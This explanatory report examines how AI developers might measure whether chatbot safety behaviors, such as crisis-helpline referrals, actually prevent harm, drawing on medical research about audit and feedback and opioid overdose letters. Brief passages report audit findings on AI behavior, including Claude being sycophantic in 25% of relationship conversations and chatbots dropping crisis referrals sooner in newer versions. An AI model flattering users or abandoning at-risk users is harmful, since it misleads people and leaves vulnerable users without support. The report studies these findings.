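# How AI developers can learn whether their models' safety behaviors prevent harm

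## What a developer can see and what it needs to know

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn how to reply by training on very large amounts of text. People use chatbots for work, and also to talk about illnesses, debts, quarrels and sometimes thoughts of suicide. Developers, the companies that build the models, therefore train them to treat some conversations differently. A model may refuse to explain how to build a weapon, or give someone in crisis the number of a helpline. The product around the model can also flag a threat of violence to the company's staff. A *safety behavior* is anything a model or its product does to prevent harm.

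Developers can count very large numbers of their models' safety behaviors. But they seldom find out what happened to the user afterward, so they seldom learn whether a behavior prevented harm.

### From a reply to an outcome

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described what should happen when someone tells Claude that they want to die. Anthropic trains Claude to respond with compassion and point the person toward helplines, professionals or trusted friends. Separately, a classifier (a small model) scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking. When it detects them, the user sees a banner with options to chat with a trained professional or call a helpline.

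The user may then call, close the window, phone a friend or keep typing. A call may reach a counselor who helps, or the line may be busy. The *outcome* is whether people get help, harm themselves or attack someone in the hours or months that follow. The model's reply affects the outcome through what the user does next.

A developer can normally see only the first link. On its help page *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells users that crisis lines are independent organizations and that it neither monitors nor takes part in conversations with them. OpenAI does not pass ChatGPT conversations to the lines, and counselors cannot see a caller's account. There are good reasons for this separation, since people might not call if they thought a technology company was listening. But it means OpenAI can know that it offered a helpline without knowing whether anyone called. Some users come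 back and tell the model how things went, but they are a skewed sample because they don't include anyone who died.

Developers also can't see what happens after other safety behaviors. When a model refuses to give someone weapon instructions, that person may have been writing a novel, or may give up or find the instructions elsewhere. When a company reports a threat to the police, it learns what they found only if the police tell it.

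Anthropic has been fairly open about this limit. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations, from a random sample of a million, in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The transcripts could not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, whom people would have asked instead, or how they acted on the advice, so the researchers proposed interviewing people afterwards. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reported that users' language tended to become slightly more positive during supportive conversations, but warned that this measured only the words people typed in a single conversation. People may open with a problem and then discuss it in more neutral terms, which would produce the same pattern even if they felt no better.

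### What developers count instead

Because developers cannot see outcomes, they mostly rely on *process measures*, which track whether the intended action took place, whatever its effect. An example is the share of replies that follow the company's policy. The term comes from health care. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, classifies the percentage of people who receive mammograms or immunizations as a process measure and the percentage of patients who die as a result of surgery as an outcome measure. Most of the measures that health care organizations report publicly are process measures. This is reasonable because outcomes have many causes that a hospital does not control, and the statistical methods that correct for differences between patients are imperfect.

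A process measure can be adequate if somebody has already shown that the action it counts works. A clinic that counts immunizations does not need to prove again that vaccines prevent disease. Nobody has yet shown that chatbots' safety behaviors prevent suicide. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the clinically grounded tests of general-purpose chatbots and concluded that none had been shown to predict safety or outcomes among high-risk users. Clinical trials of chatbots tend to exclude people at acute risk and to use specialized systems.

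The best-known company figures are also process measures, including the 65–80% drop in substandard replies that OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Such a figure may well reflect a real improvement in what the model writes, but it doesn't measure whether the improvement helped anyone.

Chatbots that score almost perfectly on one safety measure can still behave very differently. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations, each opening with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. In every conversation the chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. The scripted user then declined the help, up to ten times. The least persistent chatbot almost always dropped the recommendation after the first refusal,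 while the most persistent kept it up through 9.94 refusals on average. Nobody has tested how either behavior affects help-seeking, so it is unknown which does more for a real person. Nepal and colleagues also note that when people searching online about suicide see crisis-line information, only a minority call.

A recommended reply might even do harm. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that a teenager opening up for the first time could take a templated helpline referral as a dismissal and be slower to seek help again. They did not test this in an experiment, and several of them worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot. Varadarajan and colleagues provide some indirect support. Among the 202 adults they surveyed, the preference for crisis escalation fell as the severity of people's condition rose.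 But preferences don't show whether a referral helps, since a person may resent one that saves their life.

### The effect of a safety behavior

What the developer needs to know is a difference between two averages:

effect = average outcome with the safety behavior − average outcome without it, for the same people.

A developer cannot observe how the same person would respond to two different replies, because each person receives only one. What the person would have done after the other reply is called the *counterfactual*. Comparing people who received a helpline number with people who did not does not reveal it, since the first group was probably in more danger to begin with. A *randomized trial* avoids this problem by assigning people to one version or the other by chance, which makes the two groups alike on average in everything else. Each group's outcomes can then be used to estimate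 what would have happened to the other group under the other version.

A developer may learn little from a process measure about whether its model's replies help people. In an invented example, a new version of a model raises the share of recommended replies from 80% to 90% across 1,000 conversations, each with a different person in crisis. That makes 100 more recommended replies. If each of them raises the chance that the person seeks help by one percentage point, one more person seeks help (100 × 0.01 = 1). If they have no effect, the number of people seeking help doesn't change, and if each lowers the chance by one point, one fewer person seeks help. The company would measure the same rise from 80% to 90% in all three cases.

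The example also shows why nobody can settle the matter just by watching what happens after an update. Suppose about 200 of the 1,000 would have sought help under the old version, so the update raises the number to 201. To detect a change that small with the usual statistical settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a true effect), a trial would need outcome data from roughly 2.5 million people in each group. A trial that tested the reply directly, with one group always getting the recommended reply and the other never getting it, would need only about 25,000 people per group, because the difference would be a full percentage point.

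Withholding a helpline number from people in crisis for a trial would be hard to defend, but a developer could compare two replies that clinicians consider equally defensible. After a refusal, one version might repeat the referral and the other might ask what stands in the way of calling. Nepal and colleagues found that only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked about such barriers, so the second version would be new for most chatbots. It is harder to find out, with people's consent, who went on to get help.

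To calculate any rate, a developer also needs a *denominator*, the total number of people or conversations among which events were counted. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets ChatGPT alert someone the user has named in advance. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Even a sign-up count would need context, since ten thousand sign-ups would amount to at most 1% of the more than a million people who, according to NPR, discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT in a week, and to a far smaller share of all its users.

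### Evidence that is valid and evidence that someone acts on

Evidence can reach a developer through three channels. *Telemetry* is the data a company collects from the use of its product, such as conversations, ratings and classifier flags. It arrives quickly and in large amounts, but usually doesn't cover what happens after a conversation ends. An *incident report* describes a particular harm or near miss, and someone sends it to a company, a regulator or a public database. It starts from the outcome, but generally doesn't include the total number of uses needed to calculate how often such outcomes occur. *Outcome studies* measure what happens to users, for instance by following them over weeks, and are slow and expensive.

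Developers do not yet have a systematic way to link usage data to real-world impacts, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), lists as an open question. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, by Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, treats monitoring actual health outcomes as a long-term ideal. Linking the data is difficult because of privacy and because different organizations hold it.

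Evidence is valid here if it shows an effect on harm, but it also matters whether anyone acts on it. Developers can act on evidence that isn't valid in this sense. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable, in 25% of conversations about relationships. It built training scenarios around the situations that brought this out, and the next model showed half the rate in a stress test. The same company measured the problem, chose a remedy and changed the product, but nobody knows whether any user's relationship went better as a result. Anthropic also could not attribute the drop to the new training data, because much else had changed between the two models.

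A sound study can still be of no use to a developer if it arrives too late or never reaches anyone who could act on it. Nepal and colleagues compared consecutive versions of five chatbots, and all five newer versions came out while the study was under way. A study that followed users for a year might well describe a product that no longer exists. Similarly, Stein and Dunlop (2024) observe in *Safe beyond sale* that incident reporting in health care works best when it is accompanied by standardized corrective actions.

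### Why medicine is a useful comparison, and where it fails

People in health care often make serious decisions without learning how they turned out. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* (Strauss, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) found no systematic mechanism for telling emergency clinicians what became of their patients. Some doctors wrote down patients' phone numbers or carried lists in their pockets, and the news they did get was mostly bad. *Exploring paramedic perceptions of feedback using a phenomenological approach* found that paramedics also rarely hear whether their diagnoses were right or what their decisions led to. In *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, a survey of emergency medical staff in Germany, 95% said they would use an official way to learn the hospital's diagnosis.

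Unlike AI development, medicine also has many randomized trials on whether feedback changes what professionals do. Most of them study *audit and feedback*, in which someone measures professionals' practice over a period and gives them the results.

The comparison is limited because a chatbot company has no equivalent of the patient's record, which often lets hospitals connect a decision to its outcome. Strauss and colleagues used such records to build a tool that shows emergency clinicians which of their patients died in the hospital, needed a higher level of care within 24 hours, or came back within 72 hours. They tested whether doctors found the tool easy to use, but not whether patients fared better.

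Doctors and developers differ mainly in who receives the feedback. A doctor is one person changing a habit, who has to notice the feedback, believe it and remember it with the next patient. Because a developer is an organization changing a product, one decision can change millions of conversations at once without anyone having to remember the feedback. However, the staff who see the evidence may have no authority over the model, a fix may cost money or drive away users, and the next version can undo it. All five of the newer chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested stopped recommending help sooner than their predecessors did. For these reasons, we cannot assume that an effect measured in doctors would be the same size in companies.

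Health services sometimes act on feedback as organizations, and those cases are closer to a developer's situation. *Feedback for Emergency Ambulance Staff* describes a scheme that began after an audit found poor compliance with a particular skill. The service changed how it taught staff to handle the situation and gave them a checklist. Individual feedback took between one and six months to arrive, and the person running the scheme worried that the delay might make it "a waste of time". That worry seems right for a paramedic trying to recall one patient among hundreds. The service could still use a six-month-old pattern to rewrite its training, and so could a developer if it had not since replaced the model.

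These differences suggest five questions to ask about any case. Does the evidence measure a process or an outcome? How late does it arrive relative to the life of the product? Who sends it? A company may treat a regulator's letter differently from a user's complaint or a number from its own staff. What is the result compared with? This standard, the *comparator*, may be the average of peers, the top performers or a fixed target. A developer that compares a model only with its own previous version can improve every year and still be worse than everyone else. Finally, who can change the model or the product in response, and did they?

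## What 292 trials of feedback to health professionals found

Feedback usually changes what health professionals do, though not by much. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of 292 randomized trials published up to June 2020. Typically, professionals who received feedback did what was recommended in about three more cases per hundred than those who received none.

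The trials had 678 arms, or groups of participants given the same treatment. In 237 trials the recipients were physicians. The trials targeted prescribing in 138 cases and test ordering in 103. Only 26 trials took place in low- or middle-income countries. Some professionals received feedback once and others every month, and it could come on paper, on an electronic dashboard or in conversation with a colleague.

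### The size of the effect

For their main estimate, Ivers and colleagues used 558 outcomes from 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback. Each outcome measured whether professionals followed a desired practice. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points (interquartile range 0.0 to 8.6). At least a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and about a quarter showed a gain of 8.6 points or more.

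The average improvement was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), more than twice the median, probably mainly because a few very large improvements raise an average but hardly change a median. For example, if five trials found improvements of 0, 1, 3, 8 and 19 points, the median would be 3 and the average 6.2. Ivers and colleagues also gave larger trials more weight when they calculated the average, and adjusted for some trials reporting many outcomes. Someone planning a single feedback program should expect an improvement closer to the median. The average is more useful for estimating what many programs would achieve together.

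*Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) describes one of the large improvements, which came from a trial in 25 hospitals in rural China. Staff reviewed each doctor's antibiotic prescribing at monthly meetings and asked the heaviest prescribers to explain themselves. Among children with upper respiratory infections, the share given antibiotics fell from 82% to 40% within six months, while in the comparison hospitals it fell from 75% to 70%. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimated effect was 29 percentage points. But the program also included new guidelines, training for doctors and education for the children's caregivers, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to feedback.

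Much of the evidence has the same problem. In the Cochrane review, 56% of the study arms included education for clinicians, and 15% included reminders. Trials that added more of these extras tended to find larger effects. Ivers and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be low in 133 trials, unclear in 41 and high in 113, which accounts for 287 of the 292. They rated the certainty of the average effect as moderate.

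Reviews of narrower topics also found useful effects that vary widely. *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, a meta-analysis of 56 trials, reports an 11% relative reduction in the volume of antibiotics prescribed. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pools six studies of feedback meant to reduce care of little value to patients. On average, feedback lowered the odds of such care by 18%. But the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect would probably fall, ran from a 52% reduction to a 40% increase, so a health service that starts such a program may not see a benefit.

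In *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* (2014), Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues added the older trials to the analysis one at a time, in order of publication. The estimated effect had settled by 2003, after 30 trials, and the next 32 barely changed it. They argued that researchers should stop asking whether feedback works and start comparing different ways of giving it. The median improvement reported in the Cochrane review fell from 4.3 points in the 2012 version to 2.7 in the later one, but the reviewers had changed which outcomes they counted, so the drop doesn't mean that feedback has become less effective. According to Ivers and Foy, effects in trials have grown slightly over the past decade.

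### Features that went with larger effects

Ivers and colleagues also looked for features that might explain why some trials found larger effects than others. They used *meta-regression*, which treats each trial's result as a data point and tests whether trials with a given feature had better results. The analysis accounted for how well professionals were doing at the start and how many extras came with the feedback.

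| Feature of the feedback | Effect in trials that had it |
|---|---|
| Data on the individual rather than the team | Larger |
| Comparison with top peers or a benchmark | Larger |
| A local champion whom the recipient knows | Larger |
| Interactive delivery, rather than only a lecture or a document | Larger |
| Facilitation, meaning help with using the feedback | Larger |
| An action plan | Larger |
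| Comparison with the average of all peers | No significant difference |
| Number of indicators measured | No significant difference |
| Recipients helping to write the action plan | No significant difference |
| Repeated delivery | Smaller |

Feedback also had larger effects where professionals had been performing poorly. This is partly because a doctor who already follows a guideline with 95% of patients can improve by at most five percentage points. Expressed as an odds ratio, the review's average effect was 1.47. If feedback multiplied the odds of good practice by 1.47 everywhere, it would raise a starting rate of 50% to about 60%, but a starting rate of 90% only to 93%.

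However, feedback does not always raise low scores. *Impact of provider feedback on quality improvement in rehabilitation services* describes a program that sent institutions their own audit results and benchmarks. The indicators with the most room to improve, such as written plans for following up patients, did not improve significantly. This was not a randomized trial. Possible reasons from earlier research are that professionals may think a low score is good enough, may not consider the indicator an important part of quality, or may lack their organization's support to change it.

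The results on comparators make sense if feedback works by showing people a gap between what they do and what they should do. Gude, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical performance comparators in audit and feedback*, found that 88 of 146 trials compared recipients with other professionals. The most common comparator was the group's average, which 37 trials used. Only 8 trials gave a reason for their choice. An average reveals a shortfall to only about half of the recipients, and the rest learn that they are already doing better than most. In interviews, some professionals with mid-range results saw no need to improve.

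Comparing people with a higher standard shows more of them that they fall short, but it may discourage those furthest below it. Gude and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Kiefe and colleagues in which comparison with the top 10% of peers produced more improvement than comparison with the average. In another trial, by Schneider and colleagues, doctors met in groups to discuss quality, and telling them who the top performers were made no difference. Some low performers dismissed high benchmarks as unachievable. Gude and colleagues therefore suggest using different comparisons for different people, for example comparing those well below average with the average and everyone else with the top 10%.

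They also advise against showing recipients only their own past results, since a rising score may still be far below the national average. Of the 17 trials that showed recipients their trends over time, 13 added another comparator. A target avoids this ambiguity, but professionals may reject a target set by an outside body they don't consider credible.

### Repeated feedback and the limits of comparing trials

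The finding on repetition surprised the reviewers. Ivers and Foy explain that they had expected the opposite because busy people can easily set aside a single report, but a gap that appears in every report is harder to ignore, especially if colleagues are improving. Earlier evidence had also suggested that repeated feedback worked better. In the 2014 analysis, the estimated effect was about 28 points for feedback given as often as weekly and 7 points for feedback given once, but only five comparisons involved such frequent feedback, compared with 52 for a single report.

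Two analyses of overlapping sets of trials thus reached opposite conclusions about repeated feedback. Several things may explain the difference. Researchers may repeat feedback when they expect a habit to be hard to change. Repeated reports may be more likely to come from automated systems, without a conversation, or recipients may stop reading them. The analyses also differed in which trials they included and which other factors they took into account.

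Meta-regression cannot separate these explanations because nobody assigned the features to trials at random. Suppose monthly feedback always improves a habit by two points more than a single report would. Researchers use monthly feedback for a stubborn habit, which a single report would improve by three points, and a single report for an easy habit, which it improves by eight. The monthly trials then show a gain of five points and the single-report trials a gain of eight, so repeating the feedback appears to reduce the gain when it actually adds two points.

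Ivers and colleagues similarly warned in 2014 that a relationship found across trials may not hold within any of them. In *Trends in behaviour change techniques for implementing and de-implementing healthcare practices*, a secondary analysis of 261 trials from the Cochrane review, outcomes clustered so heavily within studies that the researchers did not interpret their regression estimates.

A *head-to-head trial* avoids the problem by randomly assigning professionals to two versions of the feedback. *What do we know about how to do audit and feedback?* found only five such trials among the 85 in an earlier systematic review. By the 2025 review, there was enough direct evidence to recommend comparing professionals with their peers rather than giving them no comparison, and designing feedback so that recipients can pick out the most important clinical problems and act on them. These two recommendations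 deserve more confidence than most of the features in the table.

### A report that most physicians never opened

A trial in Ontario shows how hard it can be to test details of feedback design. In *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features* (2023), McCleary, Desveaux and colleagues worked with the province's health quality agency, which already offered physicians reports on their prescribing in nursing homes. The reports covered drugs that can increase the risk of falls, such as antipsychotics and benzodiazepines.

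The researchers tested four versions of the reports by varying two features. Half of the groups of nursing homes received reports comparing each physician with the provincial median, and half received a comparison with the quarter of physicians who prescribed least. The agency had rejected a top-10% benchmark because it might lead physicians to stop drugs that patients needed. Some reports gave the number of residents at risk because they were taking the drugs, and others gave the number who were safe because they were not. The researchers expected reports that emphasized risk and used the comparison with the lowest prescribers to work best.

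They randomized 267 physicians in 152 groups of homes. After six months, the average number of drugs acting on the central nervous system that each resident received did not differ significantly between any of the versions. But only 76 (28.6%) of the 266 physicians in the analysis had downloaded the first report. All 266 had volunteered to receive it, out of roughly 800 who were eligible, so fewer than one in ten eligible physicians had signed up and downloaded the first report.

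Low readership makes the null result hard to interpret. Residents whose physicians received the version expected to work best were taking 0.03 fewer drugs on average than residents in the group expected to do worst, with a confidence interval from 0.08 fewer to 0.02 more. If only the physicians who opened the report could respond to it, and they had about as many residents as the others, a reduction of 0.08 overall would mean a reduction of about 0.28 among their residents (0.08 ÷ 0.286), or roughly a quarter of the drugs those residents were taking. The trial is therefore good evidence that changing the wording of a report physicians have to log in to read will do little across a health service, but it can't rule out a substantial effect on the physicians who read it.

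There was also little to improve. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that residents were taking about three of these drugs each, but the actual figure was between 1.1 and 1.3. The physicians who volunteered for feedback were already prescribing cautiously, and those who most needed it may not have signed up. Since the trial, the agency has begun emailing the reports directly to physicians.

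McCleary and colleagues interviewed five of the physicians who had opened their reports. One said of being at the 75th percentile or better, "I maybe don't put as much emphasis on it". Another, who had been compared with the median, thought it good enough to prescribe the same amount as others. A third called the comparison unfair because the residents in their unit were unusually aggressive. These reactions suggest how feedback can fail even after someone reads it, though five interviews can't show how common they are.

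### How feedback leads to change

Brown, Gude and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory (CP-FIT)*, describe feedback as a cycle that can break at any point. They built the theory from 65 papers in which researchers had interviewed or observed people involved in 73 feedback programs. In their account, feedback has to get through these steps:

1. *Goal setting:* someone chooses the standard of care to measure.
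2. *Data collection and analysis:* someone works out how often professionals meet it.
3. *Feedback:* someone sends them the results.
4. *Interaction:* the recipients open or otherwise receive the results.
5. *Perception:* they understand them.
6. *Acceptance:* they believe them, sometimes after checking the underlying data.
7. *Intention:* they decide to respond.
8. *Behavior:* they do something differently.
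9. *Clinical performance improvement:* patients' care gets better, and the cycle starts again with new data.

In Ontario, most physicians dropped out at the fourth step. Those who read the version that counted safe residents had trouble with the fifth step, because they were used to seeing the number of residents at risk. The physician with aggressive residents did not accept the comparison, and the one at the 75th percentile saw little reason to do more.

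Moderate losses at each step of a sequence like this can leave a small overall effect. If 80% of recipients (an invented figure) got through each of the six steps from interaction to improvement, only about 26% would complete the cycle (0.8⁶). Improving one feature, such as the comparator, may therefore achieve little when people are dropping out at other steps.

Brown and colleagues summarize the influences on the cycle in three propositions. First, people and organizations have a limited capacity to deal with feedback, so it works better when it takes little effort to use, such as when they don't have to look for it. Second, they have strong beliefs about how to care for patients and tend to reject feedback that seems inaccurate, irrelevant or intended to punish them. Third, feedback is most effective when it directly supports professionals' work with patients, for instance by listing the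 patients who missed a recommended treatment.

Many professionals respond to a poor result by resolving to try harder with each patient, but Brown and colleagues found that changes to the system they work in often achieved more. Changing how a hospital stores its medicines, for example, can prevent delays for every patient. Such changes usually need money and the support of senior managers, however, and Ivers and Foy note that researchers know less about how organizations respond to feedback than about how individuals do.

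The theory is more useful for finding where a feedback program went wrong than for predicting how large its effect will be. Brown and colleagues call 42 of their hypotheses "high-confidence", but they base that confidence on what people said and did in qualitative studies, most of which had moderate limitations. Those studies gave no clear answer to some questions, including how often to give feedback.

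### How soon and how often

There is little direct evidence on how quickly feedback needs to arrive. Brown and colleagues hypothesize that feedback works better when it uses recent data, because recent data describe what recipients are doing now, which they can still change. Recent data may also seem more credible. Ivers and Foy likewise advise against long delays. This advice is sensible, but it rests mostly on theory and on what recipients told interviewers. The Cochrane reviewers did not include the age of the data in their meta-regression, so their review does not estimate how much a delay of, say, six months reduces the effect.

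How often to give feedback depends partly on how many cases there are to count. Suppose a doctor treats ten relevant patients a month and follows a guideline 70% of the time. By chance alone, the monthly score will typically vary by about 14 points in either direction, far more than the improvement feedback usually brings. The doctor could easily receive praise one month and criticism the next without having changed anything. With 100 patients a month, the typical variation would be under 5 points. Ivers and Foy accordingly suggest setting the interval by the number of new cases and the time it takes to measure a change in practice. This can conflict with the advice to use recent data, since collecting enough cases of an uncommon event takes a long time.

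### Better practice and better health

The Cochrane review's headline figures are all process measures, so they do not show how many patients lived longer or avoided an illness.

Even a small change in a practice already known to help patients, such as immunization, can matter a great deal. Ivers and Foy give the example of a trial in 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, where a program that included quarterly feedback reduced high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2%, a drop of more than a quarter. The program had no effect on more complex targets, such as diabetes control, which also depend on what patients do.

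Better scores can also be misleading. Brown and colleagues describe *gaming*, in which professionals manipulate the data or change which patients count toward their results, and *tunnel vision*, in which they neglect care that nobody is measuring. Ivers and Foy cite a study in which endoscopists who received feedback gamed their results to appear to meet their targets. They add that feedback programs rarely include measures to detect such side effects.

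A few trials have measured harm to patients directly. In one that Ivers and Foy describe, researchers randomly assigned 40 surgical departments in French hospitals to continue as usual or to receive quarterly charts of their own patients' outcomes. The charts showed changes over time, so that surgeons could look into the causes if complications increased. The risk of a major adverse event fell by 0.9 percentage points compared with the control hospitals, or about one fewer event for every 110 patients, and there were fewer deaths and intensive care stays. Each department that received the charts also had trained champions who led team meetings, kept a logbook and drew up an improvement plan. The trial therefore shows that a program built around outcome data can reduce harm, but not how much the charts would have achieved without the champions.

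## Letters telling prescribers about a death or comparing them with peers

Clinicians who prescribe opioid painkillers often don't find out when a patient dies of an overdose. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Informing Clinicians of a Patient’s Fatal Overdose Changes Their Prescribing Behavior*, these patients disappear from the practice. Living patients keep coming back for refills, so clinicians mostly see cases where the drugs have done no obvious harm. An AI developer that hears only from returning users has the same problem.

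In San Diego County, California, researchers and the medical examiner's office tried to correct this with a letter. Other researchers have tested letters that compare prescribers with their peers but don't include information about what happened to any patient. Letters cost little to send and are easy to randomize, so they are useful for learning which parts of a message change what people do. But most of these trials changed several parts at once.

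### The San Diego trial

Jason Doctor of the University of Southern California and colleagues published the San Diego results in *Science* in 2018. They identified 170 people who had died of a prescription opioid overdose within a year, and 861 clinicians who had prescribed to at least one of them. They randomly divided the clinicians into two groups and sent letters to one group, according to *Learning about fatal opioid overdoses changes prescribing behavior* (2018), a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, which helped fund the trial. The analysis covered 826 clinicians and 167 deaths.

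The county's chief deputy medical examiner signed the letters. Each one notified the clinician of the overdose and gave the patient's name, address and age. It also included advice on safe prescribing and information about prescription monitoring. The researchers aimed for a supportive rather than judgmental tone.

Clinicians received the letters at least six months after a patient's death, and at least a year and a half after the earliest deaths. The patients had died between July 2015 and June 2016, according to Psychiatric News' *Opioid Prescribing Found to Drop After Physicians Notified of Patient Death* (2018), and the letters went out in 2017, according to CBS News' *Doctors Informed Of Patient's Overdose Death Reduced Opioid Prescriptions*.

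The letters reduced prescribing anyway. Over the three months starting a month after the mailing, patients of clinicians who had received a letter filled prescriptions for 9.7% less opioid medication (95% confidence interval 6.2% to 13.2%) than patients of the other clinicians. This was measured in morphine milligram equivalents, a unit that puts different opioids on a common scale of strength. Clinicians who had received a letter were also 7% less likely to start a new patient on opioids, and they wrote fewer high-dose prescriptions.

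Doctor, Stewart and colleagues followed 809 of the clinicians for longer in *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing* (2023). Between 4 and 12 months after the letters, the reduction was 7.1%, with an interval from 0.37% to 13.79%. The effect probably lasted, but it could have shrunk to almost nothing. The share of patients who were new to opioids fell by about two percentage points more in the letter group. The reduction in high-dose prescriptions did not last.

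The follow-up also shows why the control group mattered. The average weekly amount per clinician fell 60% among those who received letters, from about 328 units before the letters to 132 in months 4 to 12. Among those who received no letter, it fell 57%, from 329 to 142. A before-and-after comparison of the recipients alone would therefore have greatly overstated the letters' effect. A developer that compares a model's record before and after an update could overstate the update's effect in the same way.

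### Why the letter might have worked

Doctor and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the clinicians realized that someone was observing them, an authority had told them what to do, and the harm came to mind more easily. The trial can't separate these because the control group received no letter, so it measured the effect of the whole letter, including the signature and the advice. To measure the effect of the news of the death alone, the medical examiner would have had to send some clinicians the same advice without mentioning a death.

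Another trial tested alerts about patients who were at risk but had not died. In *Effect of Pharmacist Email Alerts on Concurrent Prescribing of Opioids and Benzodiazepines*, researchers randomized alerts about 2,237 patients who were receiving both opioids and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that makes opioids more dangerous. The alerts had no detectable effect on prescribing by the 789 practitioners who treated these patients. The absence of a death may not be the reason, because the alerts also came from pharmacists instead of a medical examiner, and by email instead of by letter.

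Receiving the San Diego letter did not mean that a clinician had caused the death. On average, about five clinicians in the trial had prescribed for each person who died, and many of the deaths also involved alcohol or illegal drugs. The Associated Press' *Doctors nudged by overdose letter prescribe fewer* (2018) recounts that one of the researchers, the emergency physician Roneet Lev, found her own name in the data. She had given 15 opioid pills to a patient with a broken eye socket, without knowing that another doctor had prescribed the patient 300 painkillers the day before.

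Those 15 pills may have made no difference, but Lev believed she could have done better by looking up the patient's records. This is a sensible lesson, because the records would have revealed the danger whether or not the patient later died. The death alerted her to a gap in her practice, but she couldn't judge from it how much harm the gap was causing.

### Adding a plan to the letter

A later trial in Los Angeles County compared two versions of the letter. The county's Board of Supervisors requires the standard letter, and every clinician in the trial learned of a death. In *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing*, Doctor, Kelley and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 541 clinicians to receive either the standard letter or a version with an "if/when-then" plan. The plan advised clinicians to keep the letter's recommendations close when their next patient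 came in with pain. Everyone who had prescribed for the same person received the same version.

Opioid prescribing fell by 12.85% more (95% confidence interval 6.83% to 18.49%) among clinicians whose letter included the plan. This estimate comes from a model that allows for weeks in which a clinician prescribed no opioids. The paper's adjusted averages also favor the plan but suggest a bigger difference, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Both groups started at about 158 units a week, and the group with the plan ended at 77, about 25% below the other group's 103.

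The Los Angeles trial measures the effect of the plan alone because both groups learned of a death from the same officials. The Cochrane review had also linked action plans to larger effects, but prescribers in Los Angeles were randomly assigned to receive the plan. No trial has directly compared the letter and plan together with no letter, but if the standard letter worked as well in Los Angeles as it had in San Diego, the combination would reduce prescribing by about 21% (1 − 0.903 × 0.8715).

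The plan also seemed to help more when clinicians received it more than once. Some had prescribed for several people who died and received a letter for each, and among them the plan's advantage over the standard letter was about 31% larger. This is weak evidence for repeating feedback, because the researchers ran the analysis after the fact and only 41 clinicians in the opioid sample were linked to more than one death. The larger advantage may instead reflect that these clinicians had more to learn from a letter that spelled out what to do.

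The letters in Los Angeles went out monthly, so some reported much more recent deaths than the San Diego letters did. The last deaths in the study occurred in late May 2020, and the last letters went out on July 8. But the delay wasn't randomized, so comparing the two counties can't show whether faster letters work better.

### What happened to the patients

Neither trial measured whether patients fared better. The amount of opioids patients receive is a process measure, even if the message that changed it was about an outcome. A lower dose may prevent one patient's overdose but leave another in pain. Someone who loses a prescription may turn to illegal drugs. Doctor and colleagues note that their study did not address the rapid rise in deaths from illicit fentanyl. They call for research on what patients report and on whether letters could lead clinicians to start more people on medication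 for addiction.

In the Los Angeles study, the letters with a plan also reduced benzodiazepine prescriptions by 8.32% more than the standard letters did. Large, sudden cuts in these drugs can be dangerous, so Doctor and colleagues checked whether more of the clinicians with the plan had cut the average dose by over 20%. They found no difference between the groups. That is mildly reassuring, but an average across a clinician's patients can hide a sudden cut for one of them. The check also didn't cover patients who needed an opioid and didn't get one.

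### Letters from a chief medical officer

In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer, the government's most senior medical adviser, wrote to 3,227 general practitioners about antibiotics. *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of the letter in 1,581 practices whose prescribing was in the top 20% for their area. The researchers randomly assigned 791 practices to the letter and 790 to no letter.

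According to the Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the trial with the Chief Medical Officer and Public Health England, the letter told recipients that "the great majority (80%) of practices" in their area prescribed fewer antibiotics per head than theirs. It also suggested giving patients self-care advice, offering them a prescription to use only if they didn't improve, and discussing the issue with colleagues. The letter came with a leaflet for patients.

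Over the next six months, practices in the letter group dispensed 126.98 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients (after adjustment for age, sex and past prescribing), compared with 131.25 in the control group. This 3.3% reduction (confidence interval 2.3% to 4.3%) amounted to about 73,000 fewer items. Printing and postage cost roughly six pence per item avoided. The effect showed no sign of fading during this period. *A systematic review of national interventions and policies to optimize antibiotic use* reports that the letter worked again when officials repeated it in 2017.

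Hallsworth and colleagues randomized the same practices again and sent some of them posters and leaflets that encouraged patients not to expect antibiotics. These did not reduce prescribing, but they had a different audience and different content from the letter, so the result doesn't show which part of the letter worked. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the peer comparison, the prominent sender and the advice.

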